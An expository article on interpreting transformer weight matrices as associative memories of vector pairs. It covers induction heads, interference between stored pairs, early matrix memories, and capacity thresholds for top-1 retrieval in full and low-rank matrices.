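# Attention weight matrices as associative memories of token pairs

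## Transformers, weight matrices and the induction task

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a passage of text, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next item. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer stores what it learns during training in its weights, most of which belong to matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the network. An associative memory links keys to values and returns a value when given its key. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) interpret the weight matrices of a small transformer as associative memories whose keys and values are vectors.

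### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Bietti and colleagues worked with the 65 characters of a small Shakespeare file. The vocabulary ran to about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart. Each token k has an embedding w_E(k), a vector of d numbers that represents it at the input. The embedding carries no information about order, so many transformers add a positional embedding p_t, a second vector that depends only on the position t. If z_t is the token at position t, the state there starts out as

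x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with positional vectors built from sines and cosines. Learned vectors gave nearly identical results. Some later designs, including the models of Elhage and colleagues, use positional information only when a layer compares two positions, instead of adding it to the state.

Each layer adds its output to the state, and Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After a few layers, the state at one position is the sum of the token's embedding, perhaps a positional embedding, and the output of each layer so far, all spread over the same d coordinates. If we rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate of the state therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither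 does a single entry of a matrix that acts on it.

Most transformers also rescale the state before each layer, a step called layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues show that nearly all of this step folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only a variable scale factor. Bietti and colleagues omit layer normalization from their small models.

### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head at position t compares the state there, the query state, with the state at each position s up to and including t, the key states. In a language model it cannot reach later positions, because those hold the tokens the model has to predict. One convention holds throughout:

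attention score = (query state)ᵀ W (key state) = x_tᵀ W x_s.

W is the query-key matrix. In the original formulation, the head multiplies the query state by a matrix W_Q and the key state by a matrix W_K, then takes the inner product of the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that the score depends on these two matrices only through their product, W = W_QᵀW_K. Papers differ in which state they write first, so one paper's matrix may be the transpose of another's, but the score is the same. Vaswani and colleagues also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that W can absorb.

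The softmax function turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Three positions with equal scores get a third each. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, while scores of 4, 0 and 0 give about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Multiplying W by a constant larger than one therefore sharpens the attention without changing which position gets the most weight.

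The head then adds to the state at t the weighted sum

Σ_s (weight of s) · W_OV x_s,

where W_OV is the output-value matrix, itself the product of an output and a value matrix. Where the head attends and what it carries back are separate matters: the query-key matrix settles the first and the output-value matrix the second. A layer usually has several heads working in parallel, and their outputs simply add. Each head works in a smaller space than the residual stream, typically 64 dimensions in models with 12 heads and d = 768, so its two matrices are 768 by 768 in size but have rank 64 at most. Bietti and colleagues use one head per layer at full width, which removes this restriction.

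Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers sit between attention layers and process each position separately. The original version computes W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂. W₁ maps the state x to a larger vector, the maximum sets negative entries to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 dimensions for the state and 2,048 for the larger vector. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting them and mostly studied models without them. Bietti and colleagues replace the MLP in their simplified model with a single matrix.

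Each token k has an output embedding w_U(k). The model's score for k as the next token is the inner product w_U(k)ᵀx of this embedding with the final state x, and a softmax over the vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities.

### Why the numbers vᵀWu matter

Single matrix entries have no meaning by themselves, so a matrix has to be examined through its effect on vectors that do. Bietti and colleagues observe that a transformer constantly does something similar when it reduces high-dimensional states to single numbers of the form vᵀWu, where u and v are representations. An attention score has this form, and so does the effect of a matrix on the prediction, where u is the embedding of an input token and v is the output embedding of a candidate next token.

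The simplest model has no layers, and its score for token k after token j is w_U(k)ᵀw_E(j), which is vᵀWu with W the identity. Elhage and colleagues note that because this model uses only the current token, it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other one in the training text, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

For an attention head the states are sums, and the score splits accordingly. Take token a at position t as the query and token b at position s as the key:

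(w_E(a) + p_t)ᵀ W (w_E(b) + p_s) = w_E(a)ᵀW w_E(b) + w_E(a)ᵀW p_s + p_tᵀW w_E(b) + p_tᵀW p_s.

If the last term is large when s = t − 1 and everything else is close to zero, the head attends to the preceding position whatever the tokens are. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this pattern in a two-layer transformer they trained with 32 tokens and 32 positions. They computed these numbers for every pair of embeddings. In the first layer, the position-by-position part of the table was large one step off the diagonal, with some noise elsewhere that they attributed to random initialization and the randomness of training. When extended to include the vectors that the heads write, this kind of table gives the attention scores and outputs for any input sequence, so it completely describes a model this small.

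In a larger model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the numbers w_U(k)ᵀW_OV w_E(j) for one head fill a table of 2.5 billion entries, although W_OV itself has fewer than 600,000 when d = 768. Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for their largest entries and found habits of the model, including some odd mistakes. One head in a one-layer model may raise the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". To do so, its query-key matrix must give high scores to "in" with "keep" and to "at" with "keep", and its output-value matrix must give high scores to "mind" and "bay" given "keep". But then the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because each matrix relates only two vectors at a time and no single head of this kind can treat the three words as a unit.

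W can be read as an associative memory because, for a fixed u, the candidates v with high scores vᵀWu look like the values tied to the key u. A matrix built as a sum of outer products v uᵀ, one for each pair, produces roughly such scores. In the convention above, an attention head's key state also takes the position of the memory's key, u.

### Near-orthogonality

For the scores to pick out particular pairs, the vectors must be easy to tell apart. Ideally, any two embeddings would be orthogonal, with an inner product of zero. But a d-dimensional space has only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a model with 768 dimensions may have to represent 50,000 tokens, plus positions and everything the layers add.

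Random vectors are close enough to orthogonal for many purposes. Bietti and colleagues draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, which gives each vector a length close to one. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of d terms, each with mean zero and variance 1/d², so its variance is 1/d and its typical size is 1/√d. That is about 0.09 at d = 128, the width they use in their experiments, and about 0.04 at d = 768, while the inner product of a vector with itself is about 1. A d-dimensional space has far more than d usable directions if they only need to be near-orthogonal, with small overlaps like these.

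Among 50,000 random vectors at d = 768, a given vector usually has an inner product with a few of the others that exceeds four times the typical size, or about 0.14 in absolute value. Small inner products also add up when one score includes many of them.

Similarly, if W is a random matrix with entries of variance 1/d, then Wx has about the same length as x and is nearly orthogonal to it. A head whose output-value matrix is still random therefore writes a remapped embedding, a vector that represents the same token but points in a different direction. The state at one position can then hold both the embedding of the token there and a remapped embedding of another token, and a later matrix can act on either one with little interference from the other.

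Trained embeddings, however, are not random. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large d, the token and output embeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, so 1/√d may well understate how much they overlap. Bietti and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing their embeddings at random values, which simplifies the analysis but makes their model less realistic as a language model.

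### The induction task

Most of the work on this reading concerns a simple task called induction. Given a sequence of the form [… a b … a], in which the token b immediately followed an earlier occurrence of a, the task is to predict b. This pattern is common in ordinary text. For example, if the tokenizer splits a surname into two tokens, the second is easy to predict from the first once the name has appeared.

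Elhage and colleagues discovered how small transformers solve the induction task, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the mechanism in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position, so in the sequence a b … a, the position of b also contains information about a. The later one, the induction head, uses that information to attend from the second a to the position of b, and raises the score of b as the next token.

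A single layer is not enough because, as Muşat and colleagues note, the position of b and the second a share no information at the start. The state at b doesn't record which token came before it until an attention head adds that information. One-layer models use a cruder method, in which heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics from the training text, and copy them.

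Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial data. Their sequences follow the character-pair frequencies of the Shakespeare text, except that a few trigger characters are each always followed by the same character within a sequence. These successors are chosen at random for each sequence, so a model can predict them with certainty only after the trigger's first appearance, and only if it can use the context. The two-layer transformer predicted them with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. The one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

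The importance of induction heads in full-size language models is less settled. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and rated their own evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test at intermediate size. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and severely reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm. Because the sequences were artificial, the result is stronger evidence about repetition and pattern completion than about everything a language model does with its context.

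Induction also works on sequences that cannot have come from the training data. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a random string of tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights cannot have stored the pair "a, then b" beforehand, because it first appears in the context. If the weight matrices of an induction circuit are memories, they must store other pairs, which are useful whatever a and b are.

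## How a matrix stores and returns pairs of vectors

The outer product of two vectors v and u is the matrix v uᵀ, whose entry in row r and column s is v_r u_s. Multiplying this matrix by u gives v(uᵀu), which equals v when u has length one. Multiplying it by a vector orthogonal to u gives zero. The matrix is therefore a memory for one pair, in which the key u retrieves the value v.

A matrix can hold many pairs because outer products add. Bietti and colleagues write the general form as

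W = Σ_ij α_ij v_j u_iᵀ,

where the u_i are the possible keys, the v_j are the possible values, and α_ij is the strength with which W ties key i to value j. Most of the strengths may be zero. The pairs with nonzero strength are the stored pairs.

### Reading a pair back

The number v_jᵀWu_i scores value j as an answer to key i. Substituting the definition of W gives

v_jᵀWu_i = Σ_kl α_kl (v_jᵀv_l)(u_kᵀu_i).

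If the keys are orthonormal and so are the values, every term vanishes except the one with k = i and l = j, and the score is exactly α_ij. With random vectors, that term is still about α_ij, but the others are small instead of zero. A term that shares only the key or only the value with the pair (i, j) contains one small inner product, of order 1/√d. A term that shares neither contains two, so it is of order 1/d. At d = 128 these sizes are about 0.09 and 0.008. So v_jᵀWu_i ≈ α_ij as long as the sum of the other terms is small, which depends on how many pairs W stores.

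In a two-dimensional example, the keys are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the values are v₁ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (1, 0), and each pair is stored with strength 1. The sum of the two outer products is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix returns (0, 1), which is v₁, when applied to u₁, and (1, 0), which is v₂, when applied to u₂.

Now replace the second key by (0.6, 0.8). It still has length one, but its inner product with u₁ is 0.6. The new matrix has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and

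Wu₁ = (0.6, 1) = v₁ + 0.6 v₂.

The first key now returns v₁ + 0.6 v₂, and the second returns v₂ + 0.6 v₁. The unwanted second term in each result is interference, and its coefficient, 0.6, equals the overlap between the two keys.

The matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) avoids the error, returning exactly v₁ for (1, 0) and exactly v₂ for (0.6, 0.8). In terms of the same keys and values, it has strength 1.56 on each wanted pair and −0.94 on each unwanted one, and the negative strengths cancel the effect of the overlap. Strengths and scores therefore differ when vectors overlap. In this example, strengths of 1.56 and −0.94 produce scores of 1 and 0.

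### Top-1 retrieval and recall

Whether the unwanted 0.6 matters depends on what counts as success. Many classical memory models require the output Wu_i to equal the stored value. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, compare scores instead. Their criterion of top-1 retrieval is that the correct value outscores every competing value:

v_iᵀWu_i > v_jᵀWu_i for every j ≠ i.

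(They swap the letters, using v for the key.) With overlapping keys, the plain sum fails the classical requirement for both keys but meets the top-1 criterion for both, since the correct value has coefficient 1 and the other has 0.6. Unequal strengths can make the top-1 criterion fail too. If the second pair has strength 2, the first key returns v₁ + 1.2 v₂, where the wrong value has the larger coefficient.

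Recall is the share of stored pairs that meet the top-1 criterion. To measure it, Bietti and colleagues list the pairs that a matrix should store. For each pair, they score every candidate value against the key and check whether the correct value scores highest. With 65 characters as candidates, guessing would give a recall of about 1.5%.

Recall depends only on whether the correct match has the highest score, but softmax weights also depend on the gaps between scores. For example, scores of 1 and 0.6 become weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. A query-key matrix can therefore have perfect recall in a head that still spreads its attention widely.

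### The early matrix memories

Matrix memories are almost fifty years older than the transformer. In the 1960s several researchers proposed that memory in the brain works like a hologram, which spreads a record of an image over a whole photographic plate. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued that simpler devices could do better. One was the associative net, a grid of input lines crossing output lines, with an on/off switch at each crossing.

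A pattern in the net is a set of a few lines. To store a pair, one activates the input and output patterns together and turns on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line. A switch that is already on stays on. To recall the output, one sends a pulse down each line of the input pattern. An output line receives a pulse through each switch that is on and fires if it receives as many pulses as there are active input lines.

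*Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, includes an example with eight input lines and eight output lines. Storing four pairs of three-line patterns turns on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the input patterns return exactly the right output, but the input 1, 2, 3 returns 3, 4, 6, 7 instead of 4, 6, 7. Output line 3 reaches the threshold because one of the other pairs connected it to input 2 and another connected it to inputs 1 and 3. Interference therefore also occurs in a memory whose entries are all zero or one.

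Willshaw also writes the net in matrix form. The stored matrix is the sum of the outer products of the patterns, except that an entry counts as one however many pairs contribute to it. At recall, the threshold on each output line removes most of the noise. Willshaw and his co-authors held that a purely linear device could not do this. In a transformer, the matrix is linear, and the softmax compares the scores afterwards.

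Three years later, *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) described a version without the cut-off, which stores keys q and data x as the matrix c Σ x qᵀ, with the same constant c for every pair. This plain sum, the correlation matrix memory, is the special case of Bietti and colleagues' definition in which every stored pair has the same strength. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached a similar rule from a model in which one group of neurons projects to another, their effects add linearly, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Each entry v_r u_s of v uᵀ is such a product, so showing the network one pair of activity patterns adds a multiple of v uᵀ to its weights. The plain sum is also called the Hebbian construction, after Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that activity on both sides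 of a connection strengthens it.

All of these stores are distributed, Willshaw's term for a store in which one location helps record more than one pair. Similarly, as noted earlier, a single weight in a transformer has no meaning by itself. But in the early models the designer chose the pairs and stored them with a fixed rule, whereas a transformer's weights come from training, without it being given a list of pairs.

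### Keys and values in each matrix

Attention and associative memories use the words "key" and "value" differently. A query-key matrix stores pairs of states that should attend to each other. The key state is the memory's key and the query state is its value, though this order is only a convention. In an output-value matrix, the memory's key is the state that the head attends to, and its value is the vector that the head should add to the residual stream. In a linear feed-forward layer, a single matrix that replaces the MLP in the simplified model, the key is the current token and the values are the tokens that may follow.

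Bietti and colleagues listed a full set of pairs that would solve their version of the induction task. The counts below are for their 65 characters and sequences of 256 positions.

| Matrix | Key u | Value v | Strength | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query-key | position p_{t−1} | position p_t | 1 | 255 |
| Second-layer query-key | remapped embedding of token k, as written by the first head | embedding w_E(k) | 1 | up to 65 |
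| Second-layer output | embedding of token k after the head's value matrix | output embedding w_U(k) | 1 | 65 |
| Linear feed-forward | embedding w_E(i) | output embedding w_U(j) | log of the probability that j follows i | 4,225 |

Suppose that a and b first appear at positions 5 and 6. At position 6, the first head's query, p₆, scores 1 with p₅ and close to zero with the other positions, so the head favours position 5 and copies a remapped embedding of a to position 6. When a appears again, the second head's query, w_E(a), scores 1 with that remapped embedding. The second head therefore attends to position 6 and retrieves b's embedding, which the output matrix turns into w_U(b), raising the score of b as the next token. The stored pairs tie each position to the one before it and each token to other representations of the same token, so none of them ties a to b.

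The first head's output-value matrix is missing from the table because Bietti and colleagues left it at its random starting values, which are enough to produce the remapped embeddings. They also froze the second head's value matrix, so that head's output matrix alone has to learn the pairs.

Strengths of 1 would give very diffuse attention. If one position out of 256 scores 1 and the rest score zero, the softmax gives the right position about 1% of the weight. With a score of 10, it gets about 99%. Bietti and colleagues point out that scaling up the two query-key matrices is enough to sharpen attention this way, and the stored pairs stay the same.

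The pairs also depend on how the model represents position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer with relative positions, in which a vector r₋₁ represents "one step back" from any point in the sequence. The model's first query-key matrix is Σ_k w_E(k) r₋₁ᵀ, which pairs the single key r₋₁ with the embedding of every possible trigger. The head performs the same function as before without the 255 position pairs.

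In the feed-forward matrix, unlike the others, each key has many values with graded strengths. The softmax takes exponentials, so each strength is the logarithm of a bigram probability, which is the probability that one token directly follows another. If three tokens follow token i with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their scores are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, and the softmax turns these back into the original probabilities. Bietti and colleagues compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the matrix's predictions and the true bigram frequencies. They don't use recall here because it checks only for a single top-scoring value.

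This scheme fails for a bigram that never occurs, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no evidence from the context could then make the model predict it. Wang and Sato replace zero probabilities with a small positive number. They also note that stored bigram knowledge can only suppress tokens, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This is partly a result of how the strengths are defined, because adding the same constant to all 65 strengths for one key leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between strengths affect the prediction, and their size matters when the induction head adds its own score. A bigram probability of 0.1 lowers a token's score by 2.3, which is more than an induction head with strengths of 1 can make up for.

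### Heads with low rank

Bietti and colleagues use full d by d matrices in their construction, whereas both matrices of a real head are products that pass through a smaller space of d′ dimensions, often 64. They argue in their paper's appendix that a matrix with this bottleneck can still hold the same kind of memory.

Let the target be the plain sum Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, with keys x_i and values y_i. Start from random matrices U₀, of size d by d′, and V₀, of size d′ by d, with entries of variance 1/d, and set

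U = U₀ + Σ_i y_i (V₀x_i)ᵀ,

V = V₀ + Σ_i (U₀ᵀy_i) x_iᵀ.

V₀x_i is a short code for the key, and U₀ᵀy_i is a short code for the value. The matrix U maps the code of each key to the full value, and V maps the full key to the code of its value. Expanding y_kᵀUVx_l gives four terms. Two are inner products between the code of a key and the code of a value, and these are close to zero because U₀ and V₀ are independent. The other two are inner products between the codes of two keys and between the codes of two values. Each is about d′/d when k = l and close to zero otherwise. Multiplying by d/(2d′) therefore gives a score of about 1 for a stored pair and about 0 for any other, as with the full matrix.

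A low-rank head stores pairs with more noise, because random codes in d′ dimensions have overlaps of order 1/√d′. This is 0.125 for d′ = 64, compared with 0.036 for full vectors with d = 768. Bietti and colleagues assume that d and d′ are large enough for the overlaps not to matter, but they don't work out how many pairs a given d′ allows. The argument shows that a low-rank head can store pairs in this way, but it is not evidence that trained heads do.

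A low-rank matrix cannot store many pairs exactly. The plain sum for 100 pairs of orthonormal vectors has rank 100, so no matrix of rank 64 can equal it. Top-1 retrieval can work at a much lower rank because each key only has to score highest with its own value. For example, suppose the 100 pairs are assigned angles spaced 3.6 degrees apart around a circle, and α_ij is the cosine of the angle between pair i and pair j. The resulting matrix has rank two, because cos(θ_i − θ_j) = cos θ_i cos θ_j + sin θ_i sin θ_j. Every key scores 1 with its own value and less with all the others, so recall is 100%. But the next-highest scores are 0.998, so the matrix would have to be multiplied by about 2,000 before a softmax could separate them clearly from the correct value.

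A pair is also harder to locate when a layer has several heads. The heads' outputs are added together, so two heads that attend to the same place can each supply half of the pair's strength. Bietti and colleagues note that a mechanism may appear in different heads or layers from one training run to the next, and that finding it usually takes causal experiments on the network.

### Comparison with vocabulary tables

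The vocabulary tables of Elhage and colleagues consist of the same read-out scores, and making one requires no assumptions about the matrix. Interpreting the matrix as a memory adds the hypothesis that it can be rebuilt from a short list of pairs and that the table's scores for all other pairs are close to zero.

A short list is possible because the entries of a table are far from independent. The two factors of a 64-dimensional head in a model with d = 768 contain only 98,304 numbers, and these determine the whole table. Even one stored pair affects every cell. With random embeddings and strength 1, it puts a 1 in its own cell, entries of about 0.04 in the rest of its row and column, and entries of about 0.001 everywhere else. A search for the largest entries will therefore find stored pairs mixed with chance overlaps, and the table does not label which is which.

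A table that covers only token embeddings can also miss pairs altogether. In the construction above, the second-layer query-key matrix pairs each token's embedding with a remapped embedding of the same token, and the first-layer matrix stores positions. Both matrices would look like noise in such a table. Their pairs appear only if the table also includes positions and the vectors that earlier heads write, as the extended tables of Muşat and colleagues do. Bietti and colleagues plot v_jᵀWu_i for their trained matrices using the vectors named in their construction. These plots are easy to check against the proposed pairs, but they would not reveal a pair that uses some other vector.

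### The objection that every matrix is a memory

Any matrix is a sum of outer products, so if calling W an associative memory meant only that W has this form, the statement would be true of every network, trained or not. For example, W is the sum of its entries W_rs times e_r e_sᵀ, where e_r is the vector with a one in place r and zeros elsewhere. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, needs at most d outer products and makes the vectors on each side orthogonal to one another. Token embeddings also work once they span the whole space, as 50,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions do, and infinitely many choices of strengths then reproduce any given W.

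With a small vocabulary, the form excludes some matrices. In Bietti and colleagues' model it excludes most of them, because a 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 entries and the form has only 4,225 free numbers, one strength for each pairing of 65 input tokens with 65 output tokens. Even there, finding the form in a trained matrix would prove little, since Bietti and colleagues show that when the embeddings are fixed and each input is a single token, gradient descent always produces a matrix of this form, plus a multiple of the starting matrix, regardless of the data.

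The claim that a weight matrix W is an associative memory can be tested because the pairs of vectors are specified before anyone looks at the weights. If the claim is true, the scores for those pairs are large and the other scores are small. For the second-layer query-key matrix with 65 possible triggers, 65 of the 4,225 scores should stand out, namely those that match a token with its own remapped embedding. A random matrix fails this test. At d = 128 its scores have a typical size of 0.09, the 65 specified scores are no larger than the rest, and recall is at chance. Using singular vectors as the pairs would not test the claim, because they are computed from W itself. Every matrix has an exact singular value decomposition, so having one implies nothing about tokens.

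The associative-memory description does not fit every matrix, and even trained matrices can fail to fit it. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the layers together, their measures for the output and feed-forward matrices became slightly worse late in training, and they acknowledged that their guess about the stored pairs might no longer be accurate.

However, high recall is not enough to show that a matrix has only a few large coefficients. The rank-two matrix above has perfect recall for 100 pairs, yet thousands of its coefficients are substantial. A proper test must also check the scores of the wrong pairs.

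Such a test also can't always determine how many pairs a matrix holds. Wang and Sato write their matrix as Σ_k w_E(k) r₋₁ᵀ, which stores one pair for each token. But the same matrix is also a single outer product, with r₋₁ as the key and the sum of all the token embeddings as the value. Both descriptions give the same scores. The test can check the pattern that both predict, in which "one step back" scores highly with every token and the other offsets score close to zero.

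## Interference between pairs and the capacity of one matrix

Every pair that a matrix stores interferes with the retrieval of the others, so a matrix of a given size can hold only a limited number. The limit depends on what counts as retrieval. If the output Wu_i has to equal the value v_i exactly, a d by d matrix can hold only d arbitrary pairs, because d linearly independent keys and their values determine the matrix. Top-1 retrieval requires only that the correct value outscore the others, and its limit grows almost as fast as the number of entries, d². Most of the results below assume n independent random keys and n independent random values, with each key paired with its own value. All logarithms are natural.

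### The size of the interference

In the plain sum W = Σ_k v_k u_kᵀ, the score of the correct value for a key is a sum of n terms. The pair itself contributes about 1, and each of the other n − 1 pairs contributes a term of order 1/d. These small terms are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and the score is 1 give or take about √n/d, instead of n/d.

For a wrong value, no term is close to 1. The two terms from the pairs that share the key or the value being scored each contain only one small inner product, so they are of order 1/√d. The remaining terms again add up to about √n/d, which is larger when n is well above d. The wrong value's score then behaves like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ = √n/d.

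What matters for top-1 retrieval is the largest competitor. The largest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest competitor scores about √(2n log n)/d. With 1,000 pairs at d = 128, a typical competitor is about 0.25 away from zero, but the largest reaches about 0.92, almost as high as the correct value. Setting the largest competitor equal to 1 gives

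d² = 2n log n.

In an output-value matrix, the competitors are other values for the same key. In a query-key matrix, they are other keys, because the softmax compares many key states for the same query state. The same estimate applies, since transposing W swaps the two roles. But only the positions in the context compete in attention, and their number affects the estimate only through the logarithm. σ depends on how many pairs the matrix stores, including pairs whose tokens don't appear in the context.

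### The threshold for top-1 retrieval

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the plain sum retrieves all n pairs with high probability once d² exceeds n times some power of log n. A version with coarsely rounded entries also works. They then trained matrices of different sizes and recorded the most pairs each could retrieve with at least 99% accuracy. The required d² grew in proportion to n log n.

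The logarithm in their proof is raised to the fourth power, which makes the guarantee weak in practice. At n = 1,000, (log n)⁴ is about 2,300, so d would have to be around 1,500 even if the theorem's unspecified constant were only 1. The estimate above suggests that about 120 dimensions could be enough.

Barnfield and colleagues showed that, for random Gaussian vectors, the critical value of d²/(n log n) is exactly 2 as n and d grow. If the ratio stays above 2, some matrix retrieves every pair with probability approaching one. If it stays below 2, no matrix does, so no training method or storage rule can produce one, even with full knowledge of the vectors.

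The impossibility proof starts by rewriting the top-1 criterion as a list of inequalities. W succeeds only if its inner product with (v_i − v_j)u_iᵀ is positive for every key i and every wrong value j. Below the threshold, some set of these matrices almost certainly has a weighted sum of zero with all weights positive. If W satisfied all the inequalities, its inner product with that sum would be positive, but the inner product of any matrix with zero is zero, so no such W exists.

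Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold by a different method. They use the inverse ratio, n log n/d², whose critical value is 1/2. They replace the original problem with an easier one in which each key has its own independent set of competing values. A simple count in the easier problem shows where n log n comes from. A fixed matrix ranks the correct value first for any one key with probability 1/n, so it succeeds for all n keys with probability (1/n)ⁿ, or e^(−n log n). The matrix has d² adjustable numbers, so the limit should come when n log n is comparable to d². The count doesn't give the factor of 1/2, which they derived with methods from statistical physics and later proved for the easier problem. Together with the proof by Barnfield and colleagues, their proof shows that the two problems have the same capacity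 for full matrices.

### Why the plain sum stores fewer pairs

The estimate d² = 2n log n treats the correct score as exactly 1, but in the plain sum it fluctuates as much as the wrong ones do. Among n keys, the unluckiest correct score is about σ√(2 log n) below 1. That key's strongest competitor is still about σ√(2 log n) above zero. For every key to succeed, the two must not meet, so 2σ√(2 log n) has to be less than 1, which means

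d² > 8n log n.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum retrieves every pair when d²/(n log n) stays above 8. They also state, without giving the proof, that no smaller constant is enough, and a heuristic calculation by Giorlandino and colleagues supports this.

At d = 128, the value 8 corresponds to about 350 pairs and the value 2 to about 1,160. With 350 pairs, σ is about 0.15 and √(2 log n) is about 3.4, so the lowest correct score and the highest competing score are both near 0.5. The best possible matrix of the same size could hold more than three times as many pairs.

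Between the two values, the plain sum still retrieves a typical key. It fails only for the minority of keys whose correct scores are unusually low, so its recall can be close to 100% well past the point where it can no longer be perfect. Barnfield and colleagues use this fact to show that a better matrix exists. They reserve a small share of the coordinates and store the plain sum in the rest. For each key whose correct score doesn't beat the strongest competitor by enough, they store the pair again in the reserved coordinates, with a strength that depends on the shortfall. These weak keys are a vanishing share of the total, so they fit in the reserved coordinates. Because those coordinates are independent of the others, the additions hardly disturb the remaining keys.

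Trained matrices do something similar without a reserved block. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices at d = 150 and compared the scores of correct and wrong values, rescaled so that the wrong scores had a standard deviation of one. Training left the wrong scores normally distributed and moved the correct scores into the right tail of that distribution, where each had to exceed the largest wrong score, at about √(2 log n). According to their theory, below capacity the correct scores cluster just above this level, whereas in the plain sum they spread widely around a higher average.

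In the plain sum, every stored pair adds noise to all the others, and a key whose correct score happens to be high gets more strength than necessary. The best matrix gives each key just enough strength for its correct score to exceed the others.

### Small matrices

These thresholds hold in the limit of very large n and d, and convergence to that limit is slow. At d = 128, the plain sum does worse than the formula suggests for two reasons. The terms with only one small inner product are not negligible, and with 350 pairs they raise the typical competing score from 0.15 to about 0.19. The lengths of Gaussian vectors also vary, which spreads the correct scores further. So 350 pairs is probably somewhat too many for perfect recall with the plain sum.

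The best matrix deviates in the other direction. Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices at seven widths and found that the transition came at more pairs than the limiting formula predicts. They conjecture that a more accurate threshold is

d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n),

plus a remainder that grows more slowly than n log log n. A straight line fitted to their measurements had a slope of −2.97, very close to the predicted −3. Without the remainder, the formula gives about 1,800 pairs at d = 128 instead of 1,160. The exact number is unreliable because the remainder is unknown, but Giorlandino and colleagues also found that trained matrices store more than the limiting theory predicts.

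The small transformer of Bietti and colleagues is far from these limits. Its width is 128, and its second-layer query-key matrix needs to store at most 65 pairs, so d²/(n log n) is about 60. For the 255 position pairs in the first layer, the value is about 12, although these pairs aren't independent as the theorem assumes, because the position vectors serve as both keys and values. Interference alone should therefore cause few errors in this model, and its high recall is little evidence that larger models could store their pairs in the same way.

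The limit matters for a larger model. With 50,000 pairs and d = 768, d²/(n log n) is about 1.1, so even the best full matrix could not associate every token in the vocabulary with an arbitrary partner. The matrix would need a width of about 1,040 by the limiting formula, or about 850 with the conjectured correction. The limit does not apply to pairs that follow a common rule, since a single matrix can implement the rule for all of them.

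### The capacity of a low-rank head

Attention heads can store fewer pairs than a full-rank matrix because their matrices have low rank. Nichani and colleagues showed that a matrix of rank m can store n pairs if md exceeds n times a power of log n. Their construction projects the keys onto m random directions before applying the plain sum. Capacity therefore still grows roughly with the number of parameters, as it does for a full-rank matrix and an MLP layer.

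Giorlandino and colleagues found sharper constants for ranks that are a fixed fraction of d. They report the following critical values:

| Rank of the matrix | Critical n log n/d² |
|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.31 |
| d/2 | 0.46 |
| d | 0.50 |

Halving the rank costs surprisingly little. The reason lies in the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. In their theory, the singular values of the best full matrix at capacity follow the same distribution as those of a random matrix, and the best low-rank matrix keeps only the largest of them. The critical value is half the share of the total squared singular values that the kept ones account for. The top quarter accounts for a little over three fifths of the total and the top half for about nine tenths. (Integrating their formula gives a value closer to 0.45 than 0.46 at rank d/2.)

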